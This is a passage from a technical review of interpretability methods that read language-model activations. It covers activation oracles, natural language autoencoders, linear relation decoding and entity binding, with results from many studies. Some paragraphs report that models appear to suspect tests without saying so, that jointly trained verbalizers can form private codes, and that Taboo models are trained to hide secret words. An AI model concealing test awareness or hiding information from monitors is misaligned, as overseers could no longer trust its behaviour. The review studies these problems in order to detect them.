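Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the near-chance results come from poor calibration. The public oracles tend to answer "no" to yes/no questions, whatever the activation. On a test for reasoning influenced by a user's preference, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50%. But its score for "yes" relative to "no" had an 83% chance of being higher for a random case where the right answer was "yes" than for one where it was "no" (an AUC of 0.83). A bias toward "no" can't explain the arithmetic results, where the oracle had to write a number.

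Bauer and colleagues also changed the training, replacing the LatentQA questions with questions about the target model's written reasoning. A language model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The text of the first part should not reveal the answer, but its activations might. They also gave activations from five adjacent layers to the oracle, used more text written by the target model, and made the inserted activations stronger.

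Together, these changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The oracles also improved substantially on a test with identical tokens from different contexts, which text inversion can't solve.

Some of the earlier failures may also be due to giving the oracle too few activations. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 at explaining why a model was about to revise its reasoning when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match a model that had the full text, and it beat that model with 50.

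Sampling several answers also helps. On Taboo, the oracle's answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. Agreement filters out random errors well but is less useful against a strong bias, because a readout model that strongly associates broccoli with green may answer "green" all ten times.

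### An oracle's blind spot

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular model under investigation can make the oracle worse. Bauer and colleagues list this kind of training among their ideas for future work.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, using the same training tasks each time. The table shows how often the oracles found the secret word in models that were trained only on Taboo and would give hints.

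| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Word or a close associate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was therefore especially bad at finding "leaf". For models trained to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

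The oracle still contained the information. A probe on one of its late layers identified the secret word far more often than the 20% expected from guessing, but the oracle's unembedding matrix often ranked the word low. Undoing the fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than undoing it anywhere else. In a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle could still find "moon".

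The oracle probably learned to ignore the trace of "leaf" because it was present throughout training but was almost never part of the right answer. The experiment covers one model and five words in an artificial game, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are. But an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent, as is an empty J-lens readout.

### Natural language autoencoders

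Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, need no questions or labelled answers. They use two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor that rebuilds the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one whose activation it rebuilds.

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarizes what a language model would be attending to at the cut.
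2. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor comes closest to the original activation. The reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions.

If z is the description of an activation h, and R(z) is the vector rebuilt from it, the reward in the last step is essentially −|h − R(z)|². Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the second step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

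The reward doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The summaries and a penalty for departing from their style prevent this, but they also introduce Claude's assumptions about what a language model attends to.

These descriptions are generated without a question, so they can reveal things no one thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, Russian appeared in the descriptions long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. If an oracle had been asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it might have guessed yes. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also turns the activation into text before introducing the question.

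The autoencoders can also find secret words. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of activations from Taboo models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizers had trained only on the original models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the Taboo model's and had a verbalizer describe the difference, which recovered the word for most of the models. A verbalizer can't find a word by text inversion if the word is absent from the text, but it might still guess "moon" from hints about the night sky.

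A more direct test is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one example, Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. This worked about half the time, with the second line usually ending in "mouse" or "house".

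The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt rewarded even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made Claude give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the edit would have the same effect if the activation represented the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. The experiment is good evidence that the activation influences the choice, but it doesn't establish whether "belief" is the right description.

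### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The reconstruction score applies to the whole description, so individual claims can be false without lowering it. For example, an error in a clause that the reconstructor ignores does not affect the score. A false clause can even raise the score. If the description names a king whom the text never mentions, the name can still help the reconstructor rebuild the activation by indicating which dynasty the text is about.

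Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests fit this account. They ran the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts, and a smaller Claude model extracted each checkable claim from its descriptions and compared it with the text. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. They then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. True claims mattered more than false ones, but false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. These differences were clear only on average, so a claim's effect on reconstruction is a poor test of whether it is true. Claims that reappeared at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so repetition is a useful sign.

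In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from a public Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder with a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 for reconstruction, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But rewording a description also had little effect, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general subject seems to account for most of the score.

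Probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject, so many of the details probably weren't in the activation. The verbalizer may supply them anyway because of the summaries it was trained on. The prompt for those summaries asked Claude to be specific and to include examples from the text, so the verbalizer learned to write that way whether or not the activation contained the details.

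A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can also develop a private code. In Dingeto's small artificial setting, where he knew every fact, the pair learned to use false statements as signals. The share of these statements that affected reconstruction was 53–89% with the jointly trained reconstructor and 8–23% with one trained separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing a description or translating it into French barely affected reconstruction. But both changes preserve the description's claims, so these tests could miss a code in which a false claim, such as naming the wrong king, stands for something else.

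Confabulation is common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a language model to compare each claim with the source text. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. These figures overstate the number of false claims, since a correct statement about what the model plans to write next would also count as unsupported. When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the rate rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly constant for the Claude models.

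The descriptions nevertheless became more informative. Lek and colleagues gave a judge a question and either the right description or one from a closely related text with a different answer. At the start of reinforcement learning, the judge typically gave the correct answer two to three times as much probability with the right description as with the other one. Within a few hundred training steps, this ratio rose to between three and eleven. The paper's example question is who lent the book to whom, but the tests mostly cover properties such as topic, tense and sentiment, so they don't show that the descriptions get roles like lender and borrower right.

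Lek and colleagues also found that the reward misses some useful information. Suppose an activation can point up, down, left or right with equal probability, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as "horizontal". Left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer earns no reward for the description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the description. "Horizontal" then helps because it rules out up and down. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

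| Model | Anthropic's release | Lek and colleagues' standard version | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as the standard version's, so some of the confabulation was avoidable. But the text still did not support most of the claims.

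These checks all compare claims with a text, which is impossible for a claim about what the model thinks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected a test, and found them in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test. Such descriptions were rarer in real use and tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that it might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

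### Whether a description adds to the text

For auditing, a verbalizer should reveal something that a careful reader of the transcript would miss. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests this on unusual behaviour in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-27B. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would alter the behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE.

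None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. They sometimes revealed a relevant association, but misleading or incomplete outputs cancelled out the benefit. This contrasts with the clear successes on models with implanted secrets. One possible reason is that a secret word is a single concept missing from the text, while these predictions depended on how two things visible in the text were related. The tools usually mentioned both the feature that a change targeted and the behaviour. But when a change did affect the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

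## Relational facts recalled from training

"Miles Davis plays the trumpet" joins a subject, a relation and an object, and a readout can recover one of these without the others. If a lens at "Davis" lists "trumpet", the activation contains something associated with trumpets. The same list would fit a man who makes, collects or dislikes trumpets, so it doesn't show the relation. A probe that detects "plays an instrument" doesn't identify the object, because it would give the same result for the tuba player Carol Jantsch. To read the whole fact, a method would have to distinguish Davis playing the trumpet from Davis only owning one and from someone else playing one.

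Whether a single activation contains that much depends on how models recall facts.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

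1. Once the model has assembled the subject's name, feed-forward blocks in the early layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the name's last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention from the last position to the subject extracts the attribute that the relation calls for.

As with "Michael Jordan", the vector at "Davis" collects many facts, regardless of how the prompt continues. To measure this, Geva and colleagues took the logit lens's top 50 tokens at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, close to half of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For example, GPT-2's list for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off the feed-forward blocks in ten consecutive early layers cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention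 cut it by less than 30%.

They then blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%. The other words mattered in earlier layers than the subject did, so the relation seems to reach the last position before the attribute does.

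In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one layer's attention update had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This fell to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject. At the subject, just before extraction, the logit lens ranked the answer about 1,000th on average. A few very low ranks could account for much of that average, and the J-lens might do better. Still, someone reading the top ten tokens at "Davis" could easily miss "trumpet" just before the model uses it.

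Part of the fact may be stored in the weights of an attention head rather than in the activation. A head multiplies the vectors it reads by a matrix of learned weights, and that matrix can map a subject to an attribute. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights link a token of the subject's name to the answer. For such a fact, the vector at "Davis" might only need to identify Davis, and "trumpet" would first appear when the head multiplies that vector by its weights.

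Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows* (2025), added noise to the words that express the relation, then restored individual internal results to see which ones recovered the right answer. Those at the relation's last token mattered most. At that token, the logit lens increasingly lists things that fit the relation in general, such as countries after "is a citizen of". A list of instruments at the end of "Miles Davis plays the" could therefore come from "plays the" alone, before the model has retrieved anything about Davis.

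Their experiments on editing facts also suggest that models don't store facts about a subject separately. A common method changes feed-forward weights that act at the subject's name. When this method changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the model also assigns him a British club and other British attributes. Editing at the relation's last token instead raised the score for preserving other facts about the subject by more than 30%.

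Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, measured how well a probe can read the type of relation just before the model writes the object. In one prompt, the model is completing a sentence about an actor's child and is about to write the child's name. The probe had to choose among five relation types after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across four Llama and Qwen models, it reached these accuracies:

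| What the probe read | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Each attention head's contribution, kept separate | 90–91% |
| The full state after attention | 75–87% |
| Only the part of each head's contribution that came from the subject's last token | about 65% |

Most of the evidence for the relation therefore comes from other words, and some of it becomes harder to read once the model adds everything into one vector. But the prompts state the relation, so the probe may be detecting the relation stated there rather than a fact the model recalled from training.

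Models also differ in which components store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 comparison of architectures, found that early feed-forward blocks play a key role in storing facts in GPT-type models, whereas in Qwen-type models the facts are more concentrated in attention. A fact can thus lie partly in the subject's vector, partly in the vector at the last position and partly in the weights that combine them, so no single activation has to contain all of it.

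### Decoding one relation with a linear map

A lens lists whatever is prominent at the subject, but a researcher may want one particular attribute. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, built a separate readout for each relation. It takes the vector s at the last token of the subject's name, in an intermediate layer, and estimates the final vector from which the model predicts the object:

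estimate = βWs + b.

W is a matrix, b a constant vector and β a number. W and b are specific to one relation, such as "plays the instrument", and are the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues estimated them from just eight subjects:

1. For each subject, write a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", with the other seven subjects and their instruments in front of it as examples.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the final vector with respect to s, which describes how a small change at the subject's name would change the prediction. W is the average of the eight Jacobians.
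3. For each subject, subtract the product of its Jacobian and s from the model's actual final vector. The average of the eight results is b.

Unlike the J-lens, this readout covers only one relation and has a constant term.

The factor β is needed because the average slope underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured four relations and found that the actual change was about 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as W predicted. They set β to 2.25 for GPT-J.

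In a toy version, s has three numbers. The matrix for "plays" uses the first as a score for "guitar" and the second as a score for "trumpet", and it ignores the third, which represents a birthplace. The constant b adds 3 to "guitar" and 1 to "trumpet", because more of the eight reference musicians play the guitar. If the vector for Miles Davis is (0.5, 2, 3), the scores are:

| β | Guitar | Trumpet |
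| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2.25 | 1.125 + 3 = 4.125 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 |

With β at 0, the map returns "guitar" for everyone. With β at 1, the constant still outweighs the information about Davis in the vector, and only the larger β gives "trumpet". On average, the real maps also do better with a larger β. Their top token matched GPT-J's answer 17% of the time with β at 0, 43% with β at 1 and 59% with β at 2.25. Hernandez and colleagues call this match rate faithfulness. It measures agreement with the model's answer, which may be wrong, and counts only the first token of the object.

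### Where linear decoding works and fails

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, including commonsense and linguistic relations as well as facts about famous people and places. For 48% of the relations, the map produced the same answer as the model for most subjects. The table shows some results for GPT-J, with ranges where they tried several prompt wordings.

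| Relation | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| Adjective and its superlative | 92–93% |
| Country and capital | 84–87% |
| Athlete and sport | 78–81% |
| Person and occupation | 41–46% |
| Company and chief executive | under 6% |

GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the result for that relation. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose objects are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in one layer, so it may use a more complicated process over several layers.

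For the relations where the map works, it depends on the attributes that the model adds to the subject. Applying the method to the subject's input vector, before any layer had processed it, gave much lower faithfulness. A linear regression fitted to eight examples also did worse than the averaged Jacobian.

They also used the map in reverse to edit facts. To make Miles Davis a guitarist, the method takes the difference between the model's final vectors for Davis and for the guitarist Cat Stevens, then uses an approximate inverse of W to find a change in s that would produce that difference. In the toy version, if Stevens's vector is (1.5, 0.5, −1), the edit turns Davis's into (1.5, 0.5, 3), which changes his instrument but not his birthplace. After the real edit, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". Across relations, edit success correlated strongly with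 faithfulness (0.84).

This is good evidence that the model uses what the map reads, but weaker evidence that the map isolates the relation "plays". Replacing Davis's whole vector with Stevens's would also produce "guitar", and the edits worked about as well as such replacements. The test only checked for the new object, so it doesn't show whether the edits preserved Davis's other attributes, as the toy version preserves his birthplace.

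The maps can also recover a correct fact when the model gives a wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues wrote 11,891 prompts that repeat a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then leave the same sentence for the model to complete. GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. When prompts told the model to repeat the falsehood exactly, the map ranked the true answer first 63% of the time, compared with 3% for the model.

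They describe these as cases where the output contradicts the model's knowledge. The evidence is strong that the vector at "England" still encodes London. But the model probably adds London to that vector whenever a text mentions England, so finding it there doesn't show that the model considered London as an answer here and rejected it. The researcher also supplies the relation by choosing the map. A map for "plays the instrument" would presumably return an instrument even for someone who has never played one.

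### What the maps capture

A map that captured only one relation should fail on others. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Most maps did best on their own relation, but many also worked on related ones. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, scoring around 65%. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. The maps for the inside and outside colour of a fruit scored only about 30%, but each did about equally well on either question. Some overlaps reflected only spelling. For example, the map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, which often begin with the same token as the adjective.

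Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than distinct relations. So if the inside-colour map returns "red" for a fruit, this is poor evidence that the model represents the fruit as red on the inside.

They also trained a compact model to produce a map from a representation of the relation, then tested it on relations it hadn't seen. Outside arithmetic, it succeeded only when the training set included a very similar relation. On unseen arithmetic relations, such as adding a particular number, it averaged 96%. A broad property of the subject can't be enough to give the right answer here, because the answer changes with the relation. For example, 13 plus 6 is 19, but 13 minus 3 is 10. However, numbers are unusually regular, and the result may not carry over to musicians and instruments.

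Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, asked why the maps work for some relations and not others. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They suspected that the difference depends on how readily the subject evokes the answer. To test this, they built an "entity lens", which averages Jacobians over prompts of the form "X is known for", where X is always the same type of entity. This lens contains no information about capitals or fathers, but across 28 relations, the correlation between how highly it ranked the model's answer and the map's faithfulness was 0.74.

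The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better, at 0.79. The choice of lens may therefore not matter much, but the finding that success depends largely on what is already prominent at the subject seems fairly general.

The prediction fails when there are very few or very many possible answers. A map can give the right gender for a first name even if the name isn't "known for" its gender, because there are only two possible answers. The father relation has very many possible answers, because nearly every person has a different father.

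Rohweder and colleagues then tested which part of each map encodes the relation. Each map is the sum of a subject term, βWs, and a constant. They combined the constant for one relation with the subject term for another, using 24 athletes and 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The table shows how many answers were right.

| Constant taken from | With its own subject term | With the paired relation's subject term | Constant alone |
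| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport (24) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for "capital" gave as many right answers with the subject term for "largest city" as with its own. This may be because the subject term for Australia raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, while the constant raises the scores of capitals. The constant is the same for every country, so this part of the answer isn't read from the activation. The experiment covers only two pairs of relations and a few dozen subjects, but it supports the view that a subject's vector contains many possible objects and that the relation comes from elsewhere.

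### Reasons to distrust the scores

Low faithfulness can result from the method. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, replaced the averaged Jacobian with a linear probe trained on thousands of sentences. The probe used an activation from the sentence alone to predict how the model would answer a question about it, such as "What is the tense of the previous sentence?" On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the model, the probe scored about 0.9 or higher for tense and truthfulness in both models tested. For the language of a sentence, it scored 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only on truthfulness.

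The comparison favours the probe, which had far more examples and chose from a short list of answers. The two methods also used different prompts. Because the comparison tested properties of sentences rather than facts about entities, it doesn't show that a trained probe would find a company's chief executive. It does show that a failed Jacobian map is weak evidence that the information isn't linearly encoded.

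High faithfulness can be misleading too. When Rohweder and colleagues asked OLMo 3 which university people had attended, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always returned "University" would be right most of the time without identifying any institution. In the same dataset, 61% of distinct mothers' names share a first token with another mother's name.

The activation may also represent a different entity from the intended one. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the entity lens ranked the fragment "whistlebl" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen works on whistleblowing. For a star named "rho01 Cnc", it listed "machining" and "manufacturing", which fit computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools. In such cases, the readout may accurately describe the activation even though the answer key is for a different entity.

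### Two-step questions

To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model has to get from champagne to France and then from France to Paris. "France" is an unstated intermediate, like "spider" in the question about legs. Swapping such an intermediate with the J-lens often changes the answer to match the replacement.

Feed-forward blocks do much of their processing of a subject in the early layers, so if "France" only becomes available late, there may be too few layers left to retrieve its capital. A swap made after the model has retrieved "Paris" should also fail, even if the lens has the right direction for "France".

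A rival explanation is that the model never takes the two steps. "Champagne" might activate a general direction for Frenchness while "capital city" activates a direction for capitals, and adding the two could give "Paris" directly. A lens would still list "France", because the direction for "France" also contains Frenchness.

Swapping "France" for "China" doesn't by itself rule this out. Write f for Frenchness, g for the corresponding Chinese direction, n for "country" and c for "capital city". On the rival account, "France" is roughly f + n and "Paris" is roughly f + c. Replacing "France" with "China" then changes the activation by

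(g + n) − (f + n) = g − f,

which turns f + c into g + c, or "Beijing". The swap succeeds although the model has never looked up the capital of France.

But replacing "Paris" with "Beijing" changes the activation by (g + c) − (f + c), which is also g − f. The rival account therefore predicts that swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate, at every layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate changed the output considerably more often than swapping the answer, as expected if the model has "France" at that point and still has to compute "Paris" from it. The same result counts against a simpler objection, that swapping "France" works only because its direction resembles the one for "Paris".

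The argument is strong but not conclusive. Answer swaps might also fail because the J-lens direction for an answer is less accurate in the middle layers than the direction for an intermediate. In a replication on Qwen3.6-27B, answer swaps and intermediate swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the model may use a shared direction for some questions and two steps for others.

Multi-step arithmetic provides further evidence for real intermediate steps. Anthropic's researchers found that the intermediate results took effect in separate bands of layers, in the order a calculation would produce them. Adding associations in parallel wouldn't explain that order. Directions made from differences between average activations, without the J-lens, worked in the same bands.

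Even a successful swap in a two-step question identifies only an entity the model is using, not a complete fact. The same swap from "France" to "China" works for several questions, so the relation to the answer must come from the rest of the prompt. The readout "France" also doesn't include the link to champagne, since the same word would appear if the prompt had described the country by its flag, its president or the Eiffel Tower.

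## Relations stated in the context: which attribute belongs to which entity

The prompts "Alice lives in Paris, Bob in Rome" and "Alice lives in Rome, Bob in Paris" mention the same people and cities, so a readout that returns an unordered set of concepts gives Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome for both. A model could have learned Miles Davis's instrument in training, but it has to work out from the prompt which city goes with which person and keep track of the pairs in its activations. Researchers call this binding.

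The problem affects every readout that only adds up concept directions. Let a, b, p and r be the directions for Alice, Bob, Paris and Rome. The two prompts give

first prompt: (a + p) + (b + r)

second prompt: (a + r) + (b + p).

The sums for the two prompts are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter, so anything calculated from them is also equal. A real lens may weight the concepts differently in each prompt, for example by ranking the most recent city highest. The lists would then differ, but a reader couldn't tell who lives where without knowing the rule behind the ranking.

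Multiplication would break the tie. The outer product a ⊗ p is a table of every number in a times every number in p. If a model stored the pairs as outer products, the two prompts would differ by

(a ⊗ p + b ⊗ r) − (a ⊗ r + b ⊗ p) = (a − b) ⊗ (p − r),

which is zero only if both people or both cities have the same vector.

A model could also add a label t₁ to Alice and Paris and a label t₂ to Bob and Rome. This works only if the four vectors stay separate, for instance at different token positions. If they are added together, the sum is a + b + p + r + 2t₁ + 2t₂ for both prompts.

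### Testing the J-lens for roles

From a J-lens list of "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can use general knowledge to work out that a spider has eight legs. General knowledge isn't enough when the concepts are a model, a user and a plan to deceive, because either the model or the user could be deceiving the other. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests whether the J-space contains roles such as deceiver and deceived, a question that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* left open.

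Dawlah and colleagues used sentences such as "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". The doctor comes first in both but does the treating in only one. The full set varied word order and grammar, so position alone couldn't give the answer. They split the activation at the end of each sentence into a J-space component, made from up to 16 J-lens directions, and the remainder. They then trained probes to tell who acted, which guessing would get right half the time.

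| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space component | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Nearly all the readable information about roles is therefore outside the J-space component. The comparison with the random subspace is less informative. That subspace was the same for every sentence, while the J-lens directions changed, so it may have been easier for a probe to use.

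The high scores for the full activation don't show that the model has one general direction for "the one who acts". When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on some pairs of people and tested it on a different pair, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. At the token for the person in question, accuracy was 59% to 64% with the full activation and 51% to 52% with the J-space component.

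In at least one model, J-lens directions help the model keep track of who did what, even though the lens presents them as separate words. Removing the ten most active directions at the person's token reduced Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, but the model still answered 92% of questions about which person matched a professional cue correctly. Removing random directions caused almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no damage specific to roles.

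Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering, but found no more effect than from control edits. This is weak evidence, because using the J-lens to swap one person for another, such as "doctor" for "nurse", also barely changed the output of any of the three models.

### Binding identifiers

The most influential account of how models bind is close to the labelling scheme with t₁ and t₂. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B passages in which, for instance, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked where each person lives. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract identifier and adds it to the activations of both members:

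activation of entity e in pair k = f(e) + b(k)

activation of attribute a in pair k = g(a) + c(k).

Here f(e) and g(a) represent the content, such as "Bob" or "Thailand", while b(k) and c(k) are identifiers that depend only on the pair. They needn't be the same vector, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds Bob's identifier and then the country with the matching one.

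Feng and Steinhardt first tested whether the content can change while the binding stays the same. They replaced the activations of the first country with those of the first country in another passage. The model then assigned the new country to the first person and still answered correctly about the second person. When they replaced the activations of both the first person and the first country, the model paired the new person with the new country.

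Feng and Steinhardt next reversed the binding without changing the content. They averaged the activations of the first country over many passages, did the same for the second, and subtracted the first average from the second. The contributions of the particular countries roughly cancel, leaving c(2) − c(1). Adding this vector to the first country's activations and subtracting it from the second's swaps their identifiers. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the answers matched the original passage.

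| Identifiers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the original pairs, as the account predicts. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to cause the effect.

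To test whether the model simply picks the country nearest to the name, Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that the two people appeared to change places. The answers hardly changed, which rules out distance between tokens as the explanation. The identifier could still represent order, such as "first pair", because altering the positions left the identifiers in place.

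The identifiers also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, the model scored 88% with identifiers estimated from the same task, 80% with ones from a task about fruits and 71% with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Guessing would give 33%. Every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model tested used such identifiers, but in one question-answering task the model bound the information in another way.

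If this account is right, reading one activation at a time isn't enough to recover which attribute belongs to which entity. The activation at "Thailand" contains a country and an identifier, but the identifier doesn't name Bob. To link Bob to Thailand, a readout has to compare the activation at "Thailand" with the one at "Bob". A verbalizer that receives only the activation at "Thailand" could describe the country accurately but would have to guess who lives there.

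### Order, content and pointers

Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order becomes an unreliable guide in longer lists, and that models combine it with two other signals. Their experiment runs a model on two passages that pair people with food or drink:

- Original: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
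- Alternative: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They then copy the activation at the end of the second question into the same position in the first run. The resulting answer shows what information in that activation the model uses to find the drink or food.

| What the copied activation contains | New answer |
| --- | --- |
| "Look in the second pair" (positional) | jam |
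| "Look for what goes with Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| "Look for pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | tea |

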